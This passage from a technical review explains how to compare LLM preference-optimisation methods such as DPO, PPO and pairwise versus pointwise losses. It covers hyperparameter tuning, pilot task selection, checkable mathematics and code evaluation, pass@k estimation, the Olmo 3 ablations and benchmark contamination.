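The study's ranking of the methods is weaker evidence because, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, the study used a fixed β. Saeidi and colleagues also write that KTO did best on MT-Bench when training started from the instruction-tuned model, but in their table KTO scored 7.51 and IPO scored 7.60.

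### The preference pairs and the prompts

The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of method. The main early evidence is from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which started with Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model that averaged 56.8 across the paper's benchmarks. Running DPO on each of 14 public preference datasets gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0.

They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets. PPO's reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, but the size and direction of the difference varied by skill and dataset.

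| PPO score minus DPO score | StackExchange | Chatbot Arena | Anthropic dialogues | Nectar | UltraFeedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Coding | +4.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Safety | +0.6 | +12.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Truthfulness | −2.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −8.0 | +2.2 | −2.5 |

Coding is the only one of these skills in which PPO beat DPO with every training dataset. PPO's lead in average safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by visitors to a public chatbot comparison site. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. Most of the reasoning gain and much of the loss in truthfulness come from Nectar, a set of AI-labelled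 comparisons. An evaluator who had used only one of these datasets could have reached very different conclusions about safety or truthfulness, depending on which one they chose.

Ivison and colleagues ranked the preference data as the most important ingredient, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and extra prompts for PPO. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. The ranking partly reflects how widely they varied each ingredient, since they tried 14 datasets, some of them poor, but only two algorithms. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which studied 20 DPO variants, likewise found that the choice of loss made a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size.

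Evaluators also need to choose the number of preference pairs carefully. Saeidi and colleagues got their best MT-Bench scores with 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 pairs in their full dataset. The extra pairs may not themselves have caused the lower scores, because with a fixed number of passes over the data, a larger dataset also means more updates, which can move the model further from the reference. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can hold the number of updates constant or retune β and the learning rate for each dataset size.

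Prompts should have the same wording, chat template and length limit for every method, in both training and testing. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to write out their reasoning on mathematical problems. Asking for step-by-step reasoning could therefore shrink a gap that a bare question would show, so the two formats measure different things, though both are legitimate.

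### The tuning budget

The settings that matter most are β and the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO with grids of values for both settings on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best model would win about 85% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. The best settings also changed with model size and training dataset, so an evaluator can't safely copy them from another paper.

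Gorbatovski and colleagues generally tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. The β ranges differed because β multiplies different quantities in different losses. They tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and from 0.05 to 5 or more for SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens. The study took about 651 GPU-days.

Without such a search, an evaluator would have greatly underrated ASFT. Its original loss has no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. On the TL;DR summarisation task, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points to 87.2%, even though the baseline already had its best learning rate. The original loss therefore scored about 44%, not far above the SFT model's 35.6%. It trailed a tuned DPO by 47 points, and tuning β reduced that gap to four. ORPO, which also lacks this β in its original form, gained 7.0 points from tuning.

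The best β for ASFT on TL;DR was 0.001, well below the standard grid of 0.05 to 2 for that loss. The team found it only because they added smaller values. If the best setting lies at the edge of a grid, the true optimum may lie outside it. When the team trained the 8B model on UltraFeedback, three of the eight losses did best at the lowest learning rate tried, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so a wider search might improve some of the scores.

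Equal budgets also matter because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the bias grows with the number of settings tried. The team reported each loss's best score on the test benchmark itself. On the 8B model they tried about 36 settings for one loss, 18 for DPO and only seven for SimPO. A cleaner approach is to give every method the same number of runs, choose the settings on one set of prompts and report scores on another.

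#### What β changes besides the penalty

The usual view is that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that β also changes the size of the updates. Write $\Delta = g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}$ for how far training has moved the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. The slope of the DPO loss is

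$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

At the start of training, $\Delta = 0$ and the slope is $-\beta/2$. With plain gradient descent, halving β therefore halves the first update, just as halving the learning rate would. If training effectively stops once the slope is smaller than some tolerance $\tau$, the gap ends up having moved by

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right).$$

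This movement is largest when β is about $4.6\tau$. Below $2\tau$, the slope is too small from the start and the model barely moves. Above the peak, the usual rule holds, and a larger β means less movement. Kruzhilov's experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, the KL divergence per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 1.00 at 0.0025, 0.54 at 0.01 and 0.01 at 0.3.

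A sweep over β at one learning rate therefore mixes two effects. The validation loss can also hide large differences between models, because it depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov raised β from 0.01 to 0.02 and halved the learning rate. The final validation losses were nearly equal, at 0.521 and 0.522, but the run with the smaller β had drifted about three times as far from the reference model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.6%, against 62.4% for the other run.

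These experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, trained only small add-on weight matrices, and mostly used plain gradient descent. Most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales updates and hides much of the effect unless β is very small. But loss values are not comparable across different values of β with any optimiser. The practical solution is to search β and the learning rate together and record KL divergence for every run. Kruzhilov also proposes dividing the loss by β, which doesn't change where its minimum lies and lets the learning rate alone set the size of the first update.

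#### Choosing the best run

Validation loss is a poor guide to the best settings. Mahadik and colleagues measured how far the run with the lowest validation loss fell short of the best available run, on a scale from 0 (the best run) to 1 (the worst). The average shortfall was 0.62 on open-ended chat benchmarks. For the smallest model, the run with the lowest loss was the worst.

The best learning rate also depends on the benchmark. At 4 billion parameters, it was $4 \times 10^{-7}$ on the chat benchmarks and five times as high on a group of fixed-answer tests. If an evaluator tunes every method on chat and then reports results on mathematics, those results partly measure how well each method's chat settings carry over. It is better to tune on the kind of task the comparison is about.

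### Where the losses separate

The eight losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study all compute a score for each answer from its probability under the model. Most use the log-ratio of this probability to the answer's probability under the reference model. ORPO and ASFT use the log of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the answer's (length-adjusted) probability. Some losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Others are pointwise, with separate terms that push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

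DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods. ASFT, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), anchored preference optimisation (APO-Zero) and calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) are pointwise, though Cal-DPO is a borderline case because it adds separate targets for the two scores to a pairwise term like DPO's.

For TL;DR, the team used Llama 3.2 3B and had GPT-4o compare its summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. For the harder setting, they trained the 3B and 8B models on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for length.

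| Loss | Type | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
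| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

On TL;DR, all eight losses score between 87.2% and 92.6%, and seven are within 2.4 points of each other. With 500 posts, sampling error on each score is about 1.3 points either way, so the task can't be used to rank those seven. Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on three tasks, including TL;DR.

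On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise loss on both benchmarks, by an average of about five points. Mistral 7B gave the same separation between the two groups. On AlpacaEval 2, the result also holds for the average of each loss's three best settings, so it doesn't depend on one lucky setting per loss. The uneven search probably didn't create the gap, since the search on the 8B model covered at least as many settings for the pointwise losses as for the pairwise ones.

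On the 3B model, the average gap between the pairwise and pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2 was only half a point. The team computed how often a random split of the eight losses into two groups of four would give a gap as large as the real one. There are 70 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, and it occurs only when all four pairwise losses rank above all four pointwise ones. The 3B results reached that value on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2 without length adjustment. The two groups were therefore already separated on those measures, but the differences were too small to say much about any two losses.

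The same pattern appears in mathematics, where no judge is involved. The team trained Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions and compared them on six tests. The groups' scores were close on the 7B model and further apart on the 14B model. The percentages of correct answers for the 14B model on five of the tests are below.

| Test | SFT only | Pairwise losses | Pointwise losses | Gap between group averages |
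|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 71.6 | 85.9–87.3 | 83.9–87.6 | 0.3 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 40.1 | 54.2–55.0 | 50.3–51.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC23 (competition problems) | 17.2 | 26.3–28.8 | 23.8–25.5 | 3.1 |
| Minerva (technical problems) | 13.5 | 18.2–23.7 | 19.3–22.7 | 1.4 |
| AIME24 (harder competition) | 1.2 | 1.6–2.5 | 1.9–2.2 | 0.1 |

Every row uses the same models and training runs, so only the test changes. The easiest and hardest tests show almost no gap between the groups, while MATH500 and AMC23 separate them completely. Minerva scores are in a similar range to AMC23's, but the groups overlap, with SimPO at the bottom and ASFT above most of the other pointwise losses. Medium difficulty therefore seems to make separation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

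### Why the gap might depend on difficulty

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to the average score a model gives the answers to a prompt. If β = 1 and a model scores the chosen answer 3 and the rejected answer 1, subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the ranking and the difference unchanged.

| Scores (chosen, rejected) | Pairwise loss, as in DPO | Pointwise loss, as in ASFT |
|---|---|---|
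| 3, 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 1, −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The shift does not change the pairwise loss but cuts the pointwise loss by more than half. Pointwise training therefore encourages the model to adjust the overall level of its scores for each prompt, even when it already ranks the answers correctly. The team argues that this takes up capacity the model could otherwise use on pairs it still gets wrong.

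Pointwise losses fall behind pairwise losses on tasks of intermediate difficulty, where the model has enough capacity to adjust the levels but not enough to learn the difficult pairs as well. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to do both, so the two kinds of loss perform equally well. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity even to adjust the levels, and the two again perform alike.

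To test this, the team trained very small networks, with one to eight hidden units, to rank pairs of answers that were just numbers. In one version, they added 0.9 to the scores of both answers for about half of the prompts, which does not affect which answer is better. Without this addition, all the losses ranked answers equally well at every network size. With it, the pointwise losses removed more of the difference between prompts, and the pairwise losses ranked answers more accurately in networks with three hidden units. The results for the two types of loss overlapped with one hidden unit and converged above four. These results are averages over 1,000 repetitions, so chance is not a serious concern, but the experiment mainly shows that the mechanism can work.

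The evidence from real models is weaker. On the 8B model, pairwise training left more variation between prompts in the scores, as the explanation predicts, but on both 3B tasks the results were mixed. The 8B result fits the first half of the argument, that pointwise losses flatten the differences between prompts, but doesn't show that this flattening makes the answers worse. The team also had no independent measure of difficulty or capacity. They classed TL;DR as easy and UltraFeedback as hard for the 3B model based partly on the scores they were trying to explain.

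A simpler explanation is that scores near the top or bottom of a scale leave little room for differences. This probably explains part of the pattern, but it doesn't explain everything. On AlpacaEval 2, pointwise losses achieved 92% of the pairwise losses' improvement over SFT on the 3B model but only 71% on the 8B model, so the gap grew proportionally faster than the overall improvement.

The evidence that pairwise losses do better is stronger than the evidence for why. In two further experiments on mathematics, the team kept the score fixed and changed only whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. With the score from AlphaPO, a DPO variant, the 14B model averaged 31.6% with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss. With the score from another DPO variant, it averaged 28.4% and 27.5%, respectively. On the 7B model, both differences were 0.3 points or less. These results all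 come from offline training on fixed pairs, and the team doesn't claim that they carry over to online training.

### A pilot to find a suitable task

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the task, so evaluators have to measure it with the model they will use in the comparison. They can do this in a pilot for a small fraction of the full study's cost.

1. **Score the SFT model on each candidate task.** Drop tasks on which it already gets nearly everything right, and treat scores close to zero as a warning. This check alone is not enough. The SFT model scored only 35.6% on TL;DR, but almost every loss then passed 90%.
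2. **Train DPO briefly at several settings.** Three learning rates and three values of β make nine runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings after 20% to 30% of training were already informative, so nine runs stopped at 25% cost little more than two full ones. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
3. **Repeat one setting with two or three other seeds.** This gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance.
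4. **Score every run on every candidate task**, with two different judges where the task needs a judge.

| What the pilot shows | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All runs stay near the SFT model's low score | Too hard for this model | Use easier prompts or a stronger model |
| Most runs bunch near the maximum, even with poor settings | Too easy | Use harder prompts |
| Runs differ, but no more than repeats of the same setting | Too noisy | Add prompts or repeats |
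| Runs differ by more than repeats do, and the judges agree on the order | Suitable | Keep the task |

When judges disagree, the answers may be too similar to rank. Mahadik and colleagues had two language models rank nine DPO settings at each model size. For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the judges was at least 0.90, where 1 means identical orders. At 0.6 billion parameters, it was −0.27. A very small model is therefore a poor substitute for a larger one in a pilot.

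In the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the clear differences between methods came on tasks where the trained models scored between about 13% and 55%. This range is only a rough guide, because a win rate depends on the answers the model is compared against. Weaker comparison answers would raise every score without making the prompts easier.

The pilot uses only DPO so that tasks aren't chosen for having the largest gaps between methods. Some of those gaps would be due to luck, so choosing tasks this way would exaggerate the differences in the final results. For the same reason, the evaluator should settle the tasks before the full comparison starts and use new prompts for the final scores. Keeping one easy task and one hard one in the final report also helps readers see where the methods tie.

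## Testing on mathematics and code with checkable answers

Many mathematics problems have a known answer, and many programming problems come with tests. A short program can mark answers to both, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The same program can label training data.

### Building preference pairs from a checker

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs from a model's own solutions. The model wrote 20 or 30 solutions to each training problem, at a temperature high enough to make them differ. A program marked each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. Each pair combined a right solution, labelled as chosen, with a wrong one, labelled as rejected.

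A problem gives no pair if its solutions are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $N$ solutions, the chance of this is

$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

If the model has a $p = 0.1$ chance of solving a problem, the chance that its sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, leaving no pair to train on, is 59% with five solutions but only 4% with 30. The problems that drop out are mostly the easiest and the hardest, so the training set changes as the model improves. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model got fewer questions wrong each round. GRPO also learns nothing from problems where all the rewards are equal, because each reward minus the group average is then zero.

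When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, researchers can still keep the problem by using a human-written solution as the chosen answer, as Pang and colleagues did for GSM8K. But the chosen and rejected answers then differ in who wrote them as well as in correctness, so the model may lower its loss partly by imitating the human's style.

Checking only the final answer also means accepting solutions that reach it by luck. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. Pang and colleagues still got gains on ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark, so the method can work despite this noise.

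### Marking the answers

Before a program can mark a mathematical solution, it has to find the final answer in the text. Pang and colleagues told the model to finish with the words "Final answer" and, for the harder MATH problems, showed it four worked examples of how to format its answers. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) removed the model's written-out thinking before looking for the answer. During reinforcement learning, they compared answers using an algebra program, which can recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number.

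If the program can't find the answer in a solution, it marks the solution wrong. Training on checked pairs therefore rewards correct formatting as well as correct mathematics, and a method can raise a model's score by teaching only the format. Evaluators should report how often extraction fails for each model, including the SFT model, and read a sample of the failures.

For code, the quality of the tests matters most. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems. The extra tests cut the measured success rate by up to 23% for a single attempt and by up to 29% for 100 attempts. Weak tests are a bigger problem when they also label the training pairs, because the model then learns to prefer programs that pass the tests, even incorrect ones. The final score should come from hidden tests that were not used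 in training or in choosing which program to submit.

### What pass@k measures

A model that answers the same problem several times may be right only sometimes. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased way to estimate it. If a model writes $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are right, then

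$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no right answer. If 3 of 10 answers are right, pass@1 is $1 - 7/10 = 0.30$. Of the 252 ways to pick five answers, 21 use only wrong ones, so pass@5 is $1 - 21/252 = 0.917$. A benchmark's score is the average pass@$k$ over its problems.

The 2021 paper shows that putting the observed success rate straight into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 0.832 here, produces an estimate that is too low on average. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

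Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Take a benchmark of two problems:

| Model | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training has made the model much more reliable on one problem and unable to solve the other, so pass@1 rises by half while pass@10 falls by almost half. Pass@1 better predicts what a user who asks once will get. Pass@k with a large $k$ measures how many problems the model can solve at all, which matters if reinforcement learning is to follow, since a model can't learn from right answers that it never produces. Pass@k with a large $k$ is useless for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%.

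The sampling temperature affects both measures. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that a higher temperature raises the chance of sampling less likely tokens, which produces the variation that pass@k measures. At temperature 0, the model gives the same answer every time, so pass@k equals pass@1. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a benchmark that covers many programming languages, used a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@10 and pass@100, with 200 programs per problem at each temperature. Preference optimisation can make a model's answers less varied, so a single temperature may suit one method better than another. A fair comparison either uses a temperature chosen for each method on separate problems or reports results at several temperatures.

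### The DPO model that solved nothing

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on two sets of competitive programming problems, using Code Llama models. The first set, APPS, has introductory, interview and competition problems. For PPO, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. For DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the researchers used the tests to sort them into right and wrong. The table gives pass@5 percentages for the three levels, in order of difficulty.

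| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

DPO made the model worse at every size and every difficulty level. PPO did not improve the smallest model, but it nearly doubled the largest model's score on interview problems and more than doubled its score on competition problems.

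The other set, CodeContests, is harder. The 34-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 programs per problem, which were run on the public tests in the problem statement, and ten were submitted to the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Offline DPO, trained on right and wrong programs supplied with the dataset, solved none, and after one pass through the data it was generating many meaningless snippets of code.

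#### Does the source of the pairs explain it?

The offline model learned from programs that other authors had written, so a mismatch between the data and the model is an obvious possible cause. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this. They ran DPO on APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model from two starting points. It averaged 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model, which was closer to the preference data. PPO's score hardly depended on the starting point, at 13.8% and 15.1%.

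But the mismatch can't easily explain why iterative DPO also failed, since its pairs were meant to come from the model itself. It may have failed because many of the pairs came only partly from the model. When all five of the model's programs were wrong, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. On the APPS test set, the largest SFT model failed to solve about 90% of interview problems in five attempts. If the training problems were anywhere near as hard, most pairs combined a dataset solution with one of the model's incorrect programs.

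Xu and colleagues also tuned PPO more carefully than DPO. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes and found that a few values of β made little difference on APPS, but they report only one learning rate. For PPO, three changes helped a great deal: normalising the advantage estimates, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one. Without these changes, PPO with the 34-billion-parameter model scored 18.0%, 2.4% and 1.1% on the three APPS levels, well below iterative DPO. The experiments show that a carefully tuned PPO beat a lightly tuned DPO on code and that DPO can destroy a working model, but they don't show that DPO is unable to improve one.

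### Adding a likelihood term

Pang and colleagues got much better results on reasoning by changing the loss. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and added a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\alpha$ was 1. After each round, the new model wrote new solutions for the next round and became the reference model. The percentages of correct answers were:

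| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO after that SFT | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the extra term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the extra term, three rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

All the methods in the table used the model's own solutions from the first round, and the last row added two further rounds. Ordinary DPO helped on GSM8K and ARC but made the SFT model much worse on MATH, so using pairs from the model itself doesn't guarantee improvement.

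The extra term helped most on GSM8K, where it added 11 points to ordinary DPO's score. The chosen solutions became less likely during ordinary DPO and more likely with the extra term, which fits the earlier account of likelihood displacement. But on MATH, one round with the full loss beat plain SFT by only 0.9 points, so most of the first round's gain there could have come from imitation alone.

Fresh solutions also helped, since doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy only to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. The gains then shrank, and accuracy reached 81.6% after a fourth round. Better formatting probably explains little of the improvement, since the pretrained Llama-2-70B scored 56.8% when given eight worked examples.

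The extra term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added it to an iterative form of DPO for problems solved over several turns, and accuracy fell. According to that paper, the term helps when the SFT model is substantially undertrained. This may partly explain Pang and colleagues' result, because their starting model was a general chatbot. It can't fully explain the result, though, since SFT on the chosen solutions didn't fix ordinary DPO.

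*Mars-PO* (Lou, Wang and An, 2024) tested models that had already been trained extensively in mathematics. Ordinary DPO on each model's own checked solutions lowered the MATH score of Llama 3.1 8B from 50.4% to 42.5% and that of Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 83.4% to 72.2%. Adding the likelihood term reversed most of Qwen's drop but almost none of Llama's. Lou and colleagues blame overfitting, which is plausible because they trained for three passes on problems the models had probably seen before.

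Their own method kept each model's wrong solutions but took the right ones from a pool written by three models. One round of this raised Llama to 55.5%, while SFT on the pooled right solutions raised it only to 50.8%. Right solutions from other models were evidently not harmful in themselves, and Llama learned something from the contrast with wrong solutions that it did not learn from imitation.

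### Olmo 3: strong answers against weak ones

The Olmo 3 team extended this idea. They had already trained their models by SFT on long reasoning texts, and further SFT no longer helped. For the DPO stage, they took each chosen answer from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model, and each rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small one. They did not check whether the answers were right, but relied on the stronger model's answer usually being better.

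*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) had already shown that such pairs can work even when the "strong" answer isn't very strong. DPO using chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the GSM8K accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tülu 3 family by 5.5 points, although the Llama was worse at GSM8K than the larger model. On this account, the gain depends on the difference in quality within each pair.

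The next table shows how Olmo 3 scored after SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct model answers directly. AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students, OMEGA is another set of mathematics problems, and the last three rows are programming benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are older sets of short problems with extra test cases.

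| Test | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.2 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 → 74.6 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 → 80.6 | 6.7 → 23.5 → 44.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 78.1 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 → 40.5 → 45.0 | 43.1 → 45.2 → 53.4 | 14.4 → 22.8 → 28.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 → 91.4 → 89.9 | 90.0 → 91.6 → 91.5 | 69.8 → 72.9 → 77.2 |
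| MBPP+ | 63.2 → 63.0 → 64.7 | 66.7 → 67.2 → 68.3 | 56.5 → 55.9 → 60.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.3 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 |

For the Think models, DPO accounts for almost all of the improvement on LiveCodeBench and raises both AIME scores. Reinforcement learning does more on OMEGA. The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how long it runs. The 32B model scored 72.5% on AIME 2025 after 750 steps and 78.1% after 2,300.

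When Ettinger and colleagues scored the same model repeatedly, most of these scores changed by about half a point or less. Random variation in sampling the answers therefore doesn't explain the gains of five points or more. The repeated tests don't measure how much the scores would change if the model were trained again.

The Instruct model's large gains from DPO may come partly from restoring an ability the model already had. Its SFT stage started from the SFT version of the 7B Think model, which scored 69.6% on AIME 2024. Further SFT taught it to answer briefly, and its score fell to 6.7%. Longer answers also tend to score better on MATH and AIME, so evaluators should report answer length alongside accuracy.

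#### What the ablations show

To find out whether the weak answers mattered, the team trained a development version of the 7B Think model in two ways.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| More SFT, on the strong answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO, strong against weak answers | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

SFT on the strong answers made the model much worse, while DPO, which trained it to prefer those answers to weak ones, improved it. This is some of the best evidence that DPO can teach a model things that SFT on the same answers can't.

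A similar pattern appeared in the data for the Instruct model. The team updated an older pipeline, in which a GPT model judges answers from a range of models, by using better models throughout. The average over nine tests was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old data. When they included answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's gave 57.6 on its own, and combining these pairs with the GPT-judged ones gave 60.4.

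Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic-puzzle benchmark stopped improving once the training data reached 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, but AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point. In another test, adding more programming prompts made the model worse at programming.

The team also compared DPO with reinforcement learning from the same 7B SFT model, which averaged 70.1. DPO raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. These are single evaluation runs, and DPO learned from a much stronger model's answers, while reinforcement learning had only the 7B model's own answers and their rewards. The experiment shows that the stages work well together, but it doesn't establish which algorithm is better.

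Finally, the team measured pass@k on AIME for $k$ up to 32. The DPO model beat the SFT model at every $k$, although its answers were less varied. DPO had therefore done more than make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, so the test is worth repeating on a larger set.

#### Why did DPO work here?

Olmo 3 makes it harder to blame Xu and colleagues' failure simply on using answers the model didn't write, because every answer in Olmo 3's main DPO dataset came from another model. But the two setups differed in several ways. Olmo 3's SFT data included reasoning by related Qwen models, so the DPO answers were probably closer to its own output. The Olmo 3 team also divided each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, which stops long answers from dominating the loss. With their β of 5, a 10,000-token answer has an effective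 β of 0.0005 on the total log-ratio. The 7B Think model's learning rate was $8 \times 10^{-8}$, less than a tenth of the $10^{-6}$ that Xu and colleagues used.

Nobody appears to have varied these factors one at a time on the CodeContests data, so the cause of the zero score remains uncertain. Offline training is another possible cause, since Lanchantin and colleagues later got much better mathematics results from DPO using answers generated during training. An evaluator who sees a similar collapse should try a lower learning rate, a length-normalised loss and preference pairs closer to the model's own outputs before drawing conclusions about DPO.

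### Contamination and worn-out tests

A high score is weak evidence of ability if the model was trained on the test problems. The Olmo 3 team compared their post-training data with the benchmarks and removed examples that shared at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. This catches copies and light edits but can miss reworded problems.

The Olmo 3 paper checks whether its base model had memorised the test by training it with reinforcement learning on random rewards, which contain no information about correct answers. Other researchers had found that such training can still raise scores when a model has memorised the test, because it brings out the memorised answers. Olmo 3's scores stayed flat or fell, which is reassuring about the base model's training data. However, the check didn't include the DPO stage, which used answers from Qwen models with undisclosed training data.

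Contamination can bias a comparison between two methods even when both start from the same model, because one method may be better at bringing out memorised answers. The safest test problems are those published after the training data for every model involved was collected, including the models that wrote the preference pairs.

Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as models improve. The Olmo 3 report compares seven reasoning models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their scores show which benchmarks could still distinguish such models in December 2025.

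| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 87.9 | 95.2 |
| MBPP+ | 61.2 | 69.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 80.2 | 89.9 |
| OMEGA | 28.5 | 45.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 3 | 58.8 | 86.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.2 | 73.1 |

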